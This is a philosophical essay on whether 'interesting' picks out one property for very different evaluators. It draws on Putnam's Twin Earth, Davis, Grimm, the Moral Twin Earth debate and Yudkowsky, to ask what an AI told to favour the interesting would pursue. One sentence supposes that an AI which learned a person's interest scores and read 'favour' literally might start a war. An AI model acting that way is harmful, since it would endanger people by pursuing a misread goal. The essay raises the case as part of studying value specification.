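# Does "interesting" pick out the same thing for very different minds? Reference, alien values and the goals we give AI

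## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose someone tells a powerful AI system to favour whatever is interesting. Whose sense of the word settles what the system then does?

"Interesting" is an everyday word of praise for things that hold our attention or deserve to. English speakers apply it to theorems, neighbours, wars and wallpaper, and seldom ask what these things have in common. Some people also use it to describe the future they want. Elon Musk has claimed that a curious AI would keep humanity because humanity is interesting. *God Mode Is Boring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates imagined futures for interestingness separately from how well off their inhabitants are, so a world of endless bliss in which nothing happens scores high on welfare and low on interestingness. Hoek (2025) remarks in a talk abstract, *The Interesting Question*, that philosophers have largely ignored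 why some questions are interesting and others are not. The existing work comes mostly from sociology, epistemology and the theory of value. The question about the AI also needs some philosophy of language, because it depends on what a word picks out when the minds that use it differ.

An evaluator is any mind or system that judges whether things are interesting. Evaluators can be people, aliens or programs, and they may differ a great deal.

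### Three readings of "interesting"

The sentence "the reef is interesting" may mean that the reef causes interest, in that it actually holds some evaluator's attention. Anyone can check this by watching the evaluator, but it makes the truth of the sentence depend on accidents. On this reading, a proof that nobody has read is not interesting, and neither is the reef to a diver distracted by toothache.

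On a more forgiving reading, the reef is interesting to an evaluator if it *would* hold that evaluator's attention under stated circumstances, much as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Somebody has to choose those circumstances, and whether the reef counts as interesting depends on that choice. For human beings, the philosopher Lorraine Besser (2023) suggests in *The Interesting and the Pleasant* that curiosity, open-mindedness and a secure sense of self probably help people to find things interesting, while dogmatism, fear and depression probably get in the way. She leaves the final list to empirical research. It is hard to say what the list would contain for an evaluator with no fear and nothing like a sense of self.

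On the last reading, to call the reef interesting is to say that it deserves interest, whether or not anyone takes any. The philosopher Stephen Grimm (2011), in *What Is Interesting?*, illustrates the difference between taking an interest in something and its deserving interest with a familiar song whose singer you cannot remember. You may drop everything to find out the name, even though who sang the song is hardly an interesting question. Conversely, on Grimm's view, a person who does not care what the far reaches of the universe are like is failing to notice an interesting question. He also separates what is interesting from what is merely *of interest to* someone, such as the address of their dentist, and an AI meant to make the world more interesting would need to do the same.

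Philosophers call an attitude fitting when its object merits it, as a generous person merits admiration. Kriegel, in *A Fitting-Attitude Approach to Aesthetic Value?*, extends this kind of account from ethics to the beautiful, the sublime and the powerful. *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions* applies it to emotions such as surprise and curiosity. On this view, curiosity can be misplaced, just as fear of a harmless spider is.

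There is also some doubt about what the word describes. Besser holds that, in the sense she cares about, it describes experiences. She imagines two women reading the same biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid, who had a sheltered upbringing, is enthralled and plans to read all ten current biographies. Anna cannot stop thinking about the daughter Kerouac left behind, and has to force herself to finish. Since both women read the same book, Besser concludes that Ingrid's experience was interesting because of what she brought to the book and how the two combined, not because the book itself was interesting. Erraticus expresses the same view in the title of *An Experience Is ‘Interesting’ but the World Is Not* (2018).

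If Besser is right, an instruction to favour interesting things is an instruction about experiences, which require someone to have them. But the example of the two readers shows only that the book alone doesn't determine whether a reader finds it interesting. It leaves open whether Anna missed something that merited her interest, and a defender of the merit reading will say that she did.

### What a word picks out

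A speaker attaches some idea to a word, and what the word picks out in the world is its reference. The extension of a general term such as "rabbit" is the set of all the things it is true of, in this case all rabbits. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, shows that two phrases can express different concepts but have the same extension. His examples are "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ also has the other, the two phrases are true of exactly the same animals, though the concepts plainly differ. Putnam adds that treating an extension as a set is a severe idealisation, since ordinary words have borderline cases and even the border is fuzzy. That caution applies especially to "interesting", because things can be more or less interesting.

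His best-known argument concerns the reverse case, in which one idea has two extensions. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its seas and taps is not H2O but something with a long and complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have told the liquids apart, an Englishman named Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every belief, feeling and silent thought. Yet Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O, while his double's is true of XYZ. Putnam argues that their shared state of mind therefore cannot by itself determine the word's extension.

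Reference-fixing is whatever makes a word pick out one thing and not another. In Putnam's account, a speaker points at a sample and means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as this. It may take a great deal of science to discover whether two samples are the same liquid. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth in 1750 and called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, though nobody at the time could have known. Putnam also says that his concept of an elm is identical to his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" still picks out elms, so something other than his concept must fix what the word refers to.

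Some critics reply that the Oscars' thoughts differ because one man is thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ. That may save the idea that meanings are in the head, but the same word, with the same inner description, still has two extensions. Philosophers have since made versions of the case that use a moral word instead of "water".

"Interesting" could work as "water" does. A speaker might point at a proof, a reef and a war and say "things like these". If the samples had some hidden nature in common, people with opposite tastes could still be talking about one property, and some of them could be mistaken about it. In Putnam's sketch, pointing succeeds only if the sample is the same stuff as most of what the community has been calling by that name. Chemistry confirmed this for water, but nobody has found a hidden nature that interesting things share. Besser does think that interesting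 experiences share a quality, a cognitive arousal in which mental mechanisms that had been at rest start up. But that quality belongs to the experience, so "things like these" would mean "things that stir me as these do", and what counts as interesting would again depend on the evaluator.

### Davis on denied assumptions

The sociologist Murray Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, gives a more definite account of the evaluator's role. He collected widely circulated social theories and found that all of them could be put in the form "what seems to be X is in reality non-X". One of his examples is Émile Durkheim's work on suicide. People had seen suicide as an individual act, but Durkheim claimed that it was more crucially a process characteristic of a society. For Davis, a theory is interesting when it denies something its audience takes for granted. He also requires a practical stake,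 without which the audience says "so what?".

A claim can fail to interest an audience in three ways. If it affirms what they already assume, they call it obvious. If it touches none of their assumptions, they call it irrelevant. If it denies all of them, they call it absurd. Whether a claim is interesting therefore depends on how it relates to what a particular audience believes.

Davis illustrates this consequence with a case in which ordinary people assume X and a discipline forms around the discovery that X is false. After a generation, its members take non-X for granted. A researcher who then shows that X was right all along will cause a stir among colleagues, while the public will wonder why anyone paid for the study. The same proposition is interesting to the experts and obvious to everyone else. Davis says the interest of an expert's claim gets lost in translation, like the poetry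 of a foreign author.

This is a first reason to think that "interesting" is evaluator-relative, meaning that which things count as interesting depends on whose responses one uses to apply the word. Davis's evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. He chose theories because they had circulated, didn't compare them with matched theories that had been forgotten, and used a template broad enough to fit a great many claims. He studied only social theories, and merely suggested that paintings and people might interest us in a similar way, by breaking expectations. To his credit, he reports that he tried to add a thirteenth pair of categories to his twelve but dropped it because he could find no convincing example for one half of it.

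His account also concerns what causes interest. Someone who believes in merit can accept all of it and add that audiences are sometimes wrong. Grimm holds roughly this view. He grants that people vary, and quotes the psychologists Paul Silvia and Todd Kashdan, who found "huge variability" in which pictures, poems and social encounters people find interesting. His own example is fireflies, which fascinate us because animals do not normally light up. In a world where nearly every creature glowed, we would ignore fireflies and marvel at the common housefly. But he thinks this variation applies to phenomena, such as fireflies, and that certain *questions* are interesting for everyone: what kinds of things there are, how the world works, how it came to be this way, and above all how one should live.

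Some cases are hard to classify, as Grimm admits, since the Big Bang seems to be both an event and a topic. A larger difficulty arises for minds unlike ours, because Grimm uses the fourth question, how to live, to explain why the first three are interesting. On his account, we want to know how the world works because we need that knowledge to live well, or because understanding is itself part of a good life for creatures like us. He does not explain why we find the question of how to live interesting, saying only that "we just do." An evaluator with a different kind of good, or with no life to plan, might have no such reason to care about these questions.

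### Two evaluators and five items

An invented example shows how many different things two evaluators can share. Mara is a schoolteacher from an inland town. Quill comes from a place where no two objects are ever alike, fighting never stops and reefs crowd every shore. Both call an item interesting to the degree that it upsets something the evaluator took for granted, as Davis might if he were defining interesting things as well as interesting theories. They score five items from 0 to 10. One is a proof that a cipher used by most banks can be broken, which every child in Quill's country learns at school. Oren, in the last column, is a trader who enters the example later.

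| Item | Mara | Quill | Oren |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| A war | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| A coral reef | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A grid of identical paperclips | 1 | 9 | 1 |

If anything above 5 counts as interesting, the word is true of the proof, the war and the reef for Mara, and only of the paperclips for Quill. They share a word and a definition, but its extensions for them do not overlap. Unlike the two Oscars, who had matching minds in different surroundings, Mara and Quill have different expectations about the same five items. On the causal reading they do not disagree, since each correctly reports what upsets their own assumptions. One of them must be wrong only if the word is about merit.

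Oren calls a thing interesting if it could move a price. The broken cipher would frighten the banks, the war has closed a shipping lane, and the reef feeds a fishery, so he picks out the same three items as Mara for unrelated reasons. This resembles the heart and kidney case, but the match is more fragile because no law of biology guarantees it. A routine report on cocoa stocks would interest Oren but not Mara. The reef may no longer surprise Mara after her hundredth dive, but the fishery would still matter to Oren. Someone who tested them on these five items alone could not tell that they mean different things by "interesting". Quill and Oren use the same word, but they share neither a meaning nor any of the items they apply it to.

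People also differ in their motives. Mara values her interest in the reef for its own sake, which philosophers call terminal value. For Oren the value is instrumental, a means to money. Even two people who agreed on the definition and on every score could want opposite things. One might want to leave the reef alone and visit it each summer, and the other to take it apart and see how it is built. Some people will do nothing about what interests them. Grimm mentions the many buyers of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* who found cosmology extraordinarily interesting but put the book down after a few pages. Mara gives the war an 8 but would end it tomorrow if she could. An AI that had learned her scores perfectly, and took "favour" to mean "bring about more of", would have a reason to start another war.

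## Two communities that use one word for different things

Mara and Quill shared one definition of "interesting", and their scores differed because they had grown up among different things. Two communities could differ more deeply if they used the word for the same purposes, such as recommending books and excusing detours, but applied it in response to quite different features of the world. Philosophers have argued over cases like this since the 1950s. They nearly always discuss "good" and "right", and usually want to settle whether moral words describe anything, but much of their work also applies to "interesting".

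### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise. They understand him, but he commends the "meek and gentle", while they commend the "bold and burly" who collect more scalps than average. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), Plunkett and Sundell quote Hare's remark that the islanders find only the missionary's choice of people odd. Plunkett and Sundell disown the story's stereotype of native peoples, but retell it because so many later arguments share its form.

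A missionary compiling a dictionary could match his "good" with the island word that is true of roughly the same people, which might turn out to be the word for weaklings. Or he could match it with the word the islanders use to commend. Hare favoured the word of commendation, because the missionary and the islanders obviously disagree about what is good. If the meaning of "good" lay in the standards for applying it, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". Each side could then be right in its own language, and they would have nothing to argue about. Hare concluded that the two words mean the same thing. Since the standards differ, he took their main meaning to be the attitude they express, a view that philosophers call non-cognitivism.

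The same advice seems sound for translating "interesting". If the islanders had a word for whatever they linger over, tell their friends about and go out of their way to see, "interesting" would be a fair translation, even if they never applied it to anything an English visitor would find interesting. We would then know how to translate the word, but not whether it and "interesting" pick out one property, two, or none.

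### Boyd on what regulates a word

Philosophers who believe that moral words describe something already faced an argument from G. E. Moore. He pointed out that for any natural property, such as pleasantness, a competent speaker can sensibly ask whether it is the same as goodness. If "good" meant "pleasant", this question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried men.

In 1988 Richard Boyd offered a way round Moore's argument by treating "good" as a word like "water". On his account, quoted in Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014), a word refers to a property, roughly, when causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include procedures for recognising clear instances, beliefs that speakers pass on to one another, and deference to experts. The property then "causally regulates"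 the use of the word. H2O has regulated "water" in this way since long before anyone knew any chemistry. If some natural property, or cluster of properties, regulates "good", then "good" refers to it, and people can still wonder what goodness is, as they once wondered about water.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, points out that the account has other attractions. It lets people with wildly different beliefs about value talk about the same thing, and it lets a person change her moral views without changing the subject. To treat "interesting" in Boyd's way, we would look for the property that regulates the word's use, and might start with Davis's candidate, the denial of something an audience takes for granted.

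### The argument from Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons began publishing against Boyd in 1991. They imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, whose people speak a language almost exactly like English. The case adapts Putnam's story about water to moral words. They stipulate that on Earth the use of "right" ultimately follows the consequences of actions, as some consequentialist theory describes them. On Moral Twin Earth it follows deontological properties, which concern duties and what one may not do to people even to achieve a good result. The difference comes from temperament, since the twins feel guilt more intensely than Earthlings and sympathy less intensely. Otherwise, the twins use moral words as Earthlings do, to judge actions and institutions and to reason about well-being. They also normally act on their moral judgments and let them outweigh most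 other considerations.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. On Boyd's theory, a moral word refers to the natural property that regulates a community's use of it.
2. One property regulates "right" on Earth and a different one regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So the two words differ in reference, and neither translates the other.
4. If they differ in this way, an Earthling who calls an act "right" and a twin who calls it "not right" are talking past each other.
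5. But the Earthling and the twin seem to disagree about what is right.
6. So Boyd's theory is false.

Boyd holds the view in the first premise, and the difference in regulation is true by stipulation. The argument therefore depends on whether the two sides really disagree and whether disagreement requires a shared meaning.

Freiman compares two travellers to show why the Moral Twin Earth case is persuasive. One goes to Putnam's planet and insists that the liquid in the glass is not water. She withdraws the objection when she learns that XYZ regulates the local word, because her hosts were using it correctly in their own language. The other traveller is a consequentialist on Moral Twin Earth. When she learns that duties regulate the local word "right", she still insists that people ought to bring about the best results, because nothing she has learnt about the word gives her a reason to stop.

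The intuition depends on how alike the two practices are. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow imagine a community that calls an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity, and says that doing "obligatory" actions regularly promotes fat loss and muscle gain. This community would be talking about exercise, and nobody would suppose that it had eccentric moral views.

Horgan and Timmons think they can use the same argument against virtually any theory that identifies moral properties with natural ones. Freiman describes the dilemma such a theory faces. If it allows several rival properties to count as what "good" refers to, the word's reference is indeterminate. If it singles out one property, Horgan and Timmons will imagine a planet where, by the theory's own rules, "good" refers to a different one.

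### Replies about what the twins refer to

Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, objects that Horgan and Timmons have not described the twins in enough detail. On Boyd's theory, reference depends on a community's whole practice, including its judgements about particular cases and its ways of handling disputes. If the twins matched us in all of this, they would eventually reach the same conclusions as us, so their practice must differ from ours somewhere. Merli argues that a small difference is not a problem for realists, because a realist who can account for the moral variety already found on Earth can account for this too. If the difference is large, he doubts that our intuitions about the case are reliable.

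Merli also asks what people would say at the end of moral inquiry. Suppose Earthlings resolve every inconsistency in their views, consider and reject the twins' theory, and settle on consequentialism. Merli thinks these wiser Earthlings would deny that the twins mean "right" by their word, and that we should defer to the Earthlings. The dispute looks like a disagreement to us partly because both theories capture something in our own unrefined thinking. Finally, he suggests that even if an Earthling and a twin use "right" for different properties, they can still clash over what he calls the last ought before action, the final verdict on what to do.

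It is an open question how many stable moral views careful reflection could lead to. The blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) argues that there are surely several coherent moral views, and that careful reflection could lead to any of them from a suitable starting point. Requiring people to reflect *correctly* would assume an answer to which view is correct. Merli suspects that few views are stable, because those that mix consequences with duties tend not to hold up under scrutiny. He sets aside the case in which two similar theories are both stable.

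*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because it contains an epistemic constraint. Boyd requires the use of a word to give speakers significant access to the property it refers to, so that what they say with the word helps them find out about the property. A causal link alone is not enough. To show that the twins' word refers to something else, Horgan and Timmons would have to show that the twins' moral inquiries are a way of learning about a different property, not just that something different causes the twins to use the word.

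Sayre-McCord keeps the comparison with "water", but he thinks we defer to the best moral theory, rather than to a science like chemistry, about which things count as the same kind when we call them "good". That theory might group together things that a scientist would never put in one class. On his view, the twins' "good" refers to what ours does if their use of it responds in the right way to things that are in fact good, even if all the good things they meet are satisfied preferences and all the ones we meet are pleasures. He uses the same idea to explain why utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls, who apply "just" by different tests, seem to hold competing views about one subject.

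Sayre-McCord accepts that the answer can go the other way. A community might use "justice" only for conformity with its existing rules, when neither the rules nor the conduct is even approximately just. He would say that its members were not talking about justice, however firmly the word guided their behaviour, and that we would still disagree with them about what ought to guide it. The difficulty is that we have to know what is good, or have a theory of it, before we can tell whether the twins are talking about it.

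Freiman thinks Boyd's mistake was to treat "good" like "gold". All gold things share an intrinsic property, but a big ant and a big elephant share no such property, because each is big only for its kind. Following the philosopher Peter Geach, Freiman argues that "good" works like "big". A good knife cuts well, and a morally good human being does well at what is characteristic of human beings. If Earthlings and twins share that characteristic way of functioning, "good human being" refers to the same thing on both planets, whatever anyone believes about it, and at least one side in the dispute is mistaken. Freiman compares this to ethologists on the two planets disagreeing about whether good lions have sharp claws, when both planets have the same lions.

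Freiman then considers twins who evolved to be more like rational worker ants than like us. They have unbounded sympathy, no partiality towards kin and little concern for their own lives. He accepts that "good human being" would refer to something else on their planet, but finds this harmless because "good lion" and "good elephant" already refer to different properties. This is a fair reply to Horgan and Timmons, whose argument works only if the natural facts on the two planets are roughly the same. But it means that his account guarantees a common subject only to communities with a common nature.

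### Whether the intuition is evidence

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition of disagreement, but denies that this intuition is any evidence of what moral words mean. In Putnam's case, English speakers decide whether to apply their own word "water" to a liquid, and their refusal may reveal something about how they use it. In Moral Twin Earth, they have to judge whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of theirs. Dowell argues that knowing English doesn't give anyone that ability. A person who can talk well about elms may not know how a word in an invented language would have to be used to translate as "elm".

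She supports this with facts about how children learn to speak. By the end of high school the average child knows about sixty thousand words, many of them learned from a single encounter. Blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones, though they must have different ways of recognising water. These speakers need to share only an ability to communicate, coordinate and collect information. Children learn moral words early, and it is hard to believe that a small child who can use "wrong" has the skills of a field linguist. Dowell also regards meaning as a theoretical notion, like that of a biological process, and we don't rely on untrained people to judge whether two processes in a cell are of the same type.

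If she is right, the intuition can neither refute Boyd nor confirm his rivals' views, though many of them count it in their favour. Her argument also doesn't change the practical conflict. The missionary wants the scalping to stop and the islanders want it to continue, and we can know that without any view about what "good" means.

### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

Hare inferred from the two sides' disagreement that they meant the same thing. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference, arguing that people can and often do disagree while meaning different things by the same word, because they are negotiating over how to use it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

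Two judges at a village show must award a prize for the most interesting garden. One has always called a garden interesting if it has rare plants, and the other if it has an odd layout. Each may speak truly in her own sense, and they may agree on every fact about every garden. They still disagree about which sense should decide the prize, even if neither mentions words or meanings.

Plunkett and Sundell hold that such negotiation is very common. They offer it as a strong candidate for explaining moral disputes, though they don't insist that it explains any particular one. People tend to do what they call good, so an argument over the word can also be an argument over what to do. This is a reply to the obvious objection that the missionary did not come to change how people use a word.

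Elliott and Isserow list Heimir Geirsson (2005) among the philosophers who locate the disagreement in a clash of attitudes rather than in what the speakers literally assert. The missionary disapproves of scalping and the islanders approve of it, so their attitudes would conflict even if both were speaking truly in their own languages.

Elliott and Isserow think there will usually be a conflict of ordinary beliefs too. They defend a theory on which "obligatory" refers to whatever best fits the role that a community's shared moral outlook gives the word, so communities with different outlooks may well refer to different things. They distinguish a disagreement, a conflict between two people's beliefs, from a dispute, an exchange of words.

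Their characters, Sonya from Earthrealm and Kano from Outworld, are named after characters in a video game. In one case, Kano appears to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. Sonya then finds out that on Outworld "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but Kano's view is still troubling, because some conscious beings can speak and he thinks it is fine to torture those. In another case, Kano expects a match to begin when it next rains, sees storm clouds in the east and says that the match will start soon. Sonya disagrees with him by replying that the wind is blowing from the west, even though the two statements could both be true.

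The same thing happens when Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano says that it is not. Even if each statement is true in its own language, Sonya takes hers to imply that people usually have weighty reasons to give, beyond self-interest. Kano's word is supposed to have the same kind of implication, so he takes his statement to imply that people don't usually have such reasons, and he and Sonya cannot both be right about that.

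This reply requires the two of them to share some further concept, such as a reason or what one ought to do all things considered. A critic can invent twins who differ over those concepts too. Elliott and Isserow answer that if two outlooks connect with the rest of life in similar ways but apply their words to different things, they will probably also make incompatible demands on the non-normative world. That seems optimistic, because a consequentialist and a believer in duties could agree about every motive, action and result and still disagree about what to do.

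### Practical role and attraction

On another family of views, the two communities refer to the same thing. Ralph Wedgwood has explained the meaning of moral words by their role in practical reasoning, and Matti Eklund has explored the idea that words with the same role must have the same reference. That idea turns Hare's advice to translators into a theory of reference. On this view, the islanders' word refers to what the missionary's does because both words guide praise and action, so the two sides disagree about scalps and at least one of them is wrong.

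However, even if we know the role of the word "right", which is that people act on it, we still have to ask which property it picks out. The natural answer is whichever property makes it correct to act in that way. This works if there is one such property for everyone, but a sceptic about moral facts denies that there is.

According to reference magnetism, some properties attract reference because they mark more important divisions in the world than others do. People once applied "gold" to fool's gold as well, but we still take them to have been talking about the element, because it is a far more natural category than "gold or fool's gold". Mark van Roojen has used this idea to answer Horgan and Timmons. If rightness is such a property, both communities' words could refer to it, although neither community applies its word perfectly. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, also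 tries to explain why the reference of "wrong" seems so stable. Instead of relying on attraction, he derives the stability from a theory of how an interpreter should assign contents to speakers' thoughts, together with assumptions about what is in fact wrong.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, argues that a practical question would remain even if one of these theories succeeded. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know everything about what is right and everything about what is right in the twins' sense. She would still have to decide which of the two kinds of knowledge to act on, and a theory of what the words refer to would not settle that.

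### The same argument with "interesting"

Mara, the schoolteacher, visits a planet where people use "interesting" much as she does. They recommend books and praise dinner guests as interesting, choose interesting things to study, and pity people with uninteresting lives. They differ from people on Earth in one trait of temperament, which is that surprise gives them less pleasure and completeness gives them more. If Davis was right about Earth, upsetting an assumption regulates the word there. On the twin planet, filling the last gap in a series regulates it instead. The most prized exhibit in the capital's museum is a tide register that covers two hundred years without a missing day. Mara looks at it for a minute, but her host, Tam, spends an afternoon with it every month. Tam considers Mara's proof about the broken cipher a nuisance.

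Boyd's theory implies that Mara and Tam use two words with different references. One could label the words to keep them apart, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does with the value words of different species. The argument next requires that Mara and Tam obviously disagree when she says "the register isn't interesting" and he says "it is", but the intuition that they disagree is much weaker than it was with "right". Once Mara understands what gives the twins pleasure, she might very well shrug, say "interesting to you, then" and withdraw her objection, as the traveller did with water.

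Now suppose Mara and Tam have to agree on one syllabus for a school that takes children from both planets. Mara says it would be a shame to fill the children's heads with tide tables. Tam says Mara's lessons jump from one upset to the next and never finish anything. Neither would be content with "interesting to you". Plunkett and Sundell could describe this as a negotiation over how to use the word, since whatever teachers call interesting will get the teaching time. Someone who believes in merit would say Mara and Tam disagree about what deserves the children's attention. The facts about the two planets are the same as before, but Mara and Tam now have to make a joint decision.

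The replies to Horgan and Timmons fare differently when the word is "interesting". Sayre-McCord's approach would need a best theory of what merits interest, just as it needs a best moral theory for "good". Grimm's view suggests one, on which questions about how the world works are interesting for everyone. Surprises show people where their picture of the world is wrong, and a complete record shows them regularities that a patchy one would hide, so Mara and Tam might both be responding, imperfectly, to whatever improves understanding. They would then be talking about the same thing and could learn from each other. This result is attractive, but it assumes that understanding is what makes things worth attending to, and beings who care mostly about gossip might reject that.

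Reflection is less likely to bring two communities to agree on what is interesting than Merli thinks it is to bring them to agree in ethics. In Davis's account, a generation of study can leave experts and the public with opposite reactions to the same claim, so further inquiry can make two audiences disagree more.

Freiman's comparison with "big" partly fits "interesting", since people do say that something is interesting for a piece of wallpaper. But he makes goodness relative to the kind of thing being evaluated, and Mara and Tam are evaluating the same register. To explain their different verdicts, one would have to make "interesting" relative to the kind of creature judging. In ethics this distinction makes little difference, because human beings are mostly judging human beings.

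Elliott and Isserow's method is to look for disagreement in what each speaker infers from the word. Mara's belief conflicts with Tam's if she infers that he is missing something by ignoring the proof, but not if she infers only that people like her will enjoy it.

An appeal to practical role is weaker here than in ethics, because calling an act "right" is meant to settle what to do, while calling something "interesting" only recommends attention. That recommendation is easily outweighed, as when someone says that a story is interesting but she has a train to catch. Each creature also has to ration its own attention, so the same recommendation could be good advice for Mara and bad advice for Tam. Nor has anyone yet found a natural division between interesting things and the rest that could attract both words.

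### "Right" or "tasty"

If Mara's shrug is typical, "interesting" may belong with words like "tasty". People who disagree about whether coriander is tasty seldom accuse each other of making a mistake. On the simplest account of such words, contextualism, "tasty" means roughly "tasty to me" or "tasty to people like us", so two people who seem to contradict each other can both be telling the truth. Critics object that this leaves the two people with nothing to disagree about. Plunkett and Sundell reply on behalf of contextualists that they can still disagree about how to use the word.

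Relativists try to preserve the contradiction. Max Kölbel describes faultless disagreement, in which one person asserts exactly what the other denies and neither is mistaken. Peter Lasersohn, a linguist, holds that the sentence "this is tasty" expresses the same content whoever says it, but that the content is true or false only relative to a judge. John MacFarlane holds that the relevant taste is that of whoever is assessing the claim. On his view, a person whose tastes change should take back what she used to say, even if it was true by the tastes she had then.

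MacFarlane's view suggests a test. Suppose Tam spends a year reading detective novels from Earth and loses his taste for the register. He might say "I was wrong, it isn't interesting", the retraction MacFarlane predicts. Or he might say "it was interesting to me then", as a contextualist would expect. English speakers say both kinds of thing naturally, so the test doesn't decide between the two views.

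Other habits of speech suggest that "interesting" is more like "tasty" than like "right". We can say that something is "tasty to me" or "interesting to me", but "right to me" only means that it seems right. Calling a stew tasty implies that the speaker has tried it, and calling a lecture interesting suggests that she was there, but someone can call a decision right without having witnessed anything.

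But people give reasons for finding things interesting, and they often persuade others, whereas no explanation will make coriander taste better to someone who thinks it tastes of soap. If Tam tells Mara that a kink in the register dates an unrecorded earthquake, she may go back for another look. That would not show that she was wrong the first time. He may have convinced her that the register deserved her attention all along, or he may only have surprised her, and surprise is what interests people from Earth.

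The best answer depends on which reading of "interesting" is meant. When the word reports what holds someone's attention, it works like "tasty", and the twins pose no puzzle. When it claims that something merits attention, it works more like "right", so the argument over Moral Twin Earth applies to it too. We can often tell which reading a speaker meant by whether she withdraws her claim after meeting the twins. But these are intuitive judgements about an imaginary planet, and Dowell's warning applies to them as much as to the moral ones.

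One could define "interesting" as whatever tends to interest suitable observers, much as some philosophers define red things as those that look red to normal people. Sean Holland has used Moral Twin Earth to argue against accounts of moral value that follow this model. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that his argument depends on targeting a *direct* account. If the definition of "interesting" named the observers as "us", Mara's word and Tam's would refer to different things. That would be a problem for a theory of what merits interest, but not for a theory of what causes it.

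Finally, suppose a museum on Earth hires Tam and tells him to fill a room with whatever is interesting. On most of these accounts, he begins with complete records. This can happen even where his word refers to the same thing as Mara's, because people act on their beliefs about a thing, and two people can refer to the same thing while one of them is wrong about it. Shared reference would only mean that Tam had made a mistake, which somebody might get him to see. In the table, Tam follows his own understanding of the instruction, and nobody has told him what the museum's visitors like.

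| Account of "interesting" | Do the two communities refer to the same thing? | Do they disagree? | What does Tam pursue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare: the word mainly commends | They share a meaning, but it is mainly an attitude | Yes, in attitude | Complete records, which he commends |
| Boyd: the regulating property fixes reference | No | Not in what they assert | Complete records, correctly in his own sense |
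| Merli: considered theories matter, and so does the last ought | No, if their theories still differ after full reflection | Yes, about what to do | Complete records, unless reflection changes his mind |
| Sayre-McCord: the best theory of merit sorts the cases | Yes, if both uses respond to what merits interest | Yes, and at least one side is mistaken | Complete records, until someone shows him a mistake |
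| Freiman: standards depend on kind, here the judge's kind | Only if the communities share a nature | Yes, if they share a nature | Whatever he believes suits creatures of his kind |
| Dowell: intuitions about twins are not evidence | Only an empirical theory of meaning could tell | The intuition doesn't settle it | Complete records, whatever the word means |
| Plunkett and Sundell: speakers negotiate over usage | They need not | Yes, about how to use the word | Complete records, unless he gives way over the word |
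| Elliott and Isserow: beliefs can conflict across meanings | They need not | Yes, if they draw conflicting conclusions about what repays attention | Complete records, unless those beliefs change |
| Wedgwood and Eklund: practical role fixes reference | Yes, if the role is the same and selects one property | Yes | Complete records, perhaps mistakenly |
| Van Roojen: some properties attract reference | Yes, if there is a property to attract both words | Yes | Complete records, perhaps mistakenly |
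| Contextualism, as for "tasty" | No, each word carries its own standard | Not in what they assert | Complete records, correctly by his standard |
| Relativism, as for "tasty" | They share a content, but its truth varies with the standard | Yes, without fault | Complete records, correctly by his standard |

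## Aliens who are bored by different things

Tam and his neighbours were like us in nearly everything but one trait of temperament. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) imagines aliens who differ from us more, and considers what bores them rather than what interests them. He lists three human qualities, boredom, sympathy and consciousness, and thinks that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. He says we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just those three.

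### Why breathing isn't boring

Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. His example is playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time. Changing the pixels' colours slightly each round wouldn't help, since it would still be the same game. He counts an activity as novel, roughly, if it contains something the person could learn but hasn't yet. This idea is related to compression progress, which measures how much a learner's predictions improve.

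Breathing teaches us nothing, but we wouldn't want to get bored with it. Yudkowsky therefore exempts from boredom those activities that other activities depend on and that offer too few possibilities for anyone to avoid repetition, such as breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics. He also exempts very general activities, such as thinking, which stay the same in outline but allow an immense variety of particular cases and are part of who we are. He imagines someone who is happily working out the true laws of physics, gets bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decides to believe whatever she reads on the message board 4chan. He thinks people should look for novelty between these two levels, in new games, theories and friends.

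One commenter on the essay thought a single exemption, for anything that works towards a goal, would be enough. This is simpler, but it exempts too much. A clerk who stamps forms all day to earn a salary is working towards a goal, and may be very bored.

Whether an activity seems repetitive can depend on the level at which we describe it. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious version of the chess computer Deep Blue, to which every game seems new. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run, and sees the same routines evaluate positions and sort moves every turn. The games are as varied as before, but at this level of description it has only ever done one thing. Yudkowsky has a "small unreasonable fear" that fully understanding intelligence would have the same effect on him, though he doesn't expect it to.

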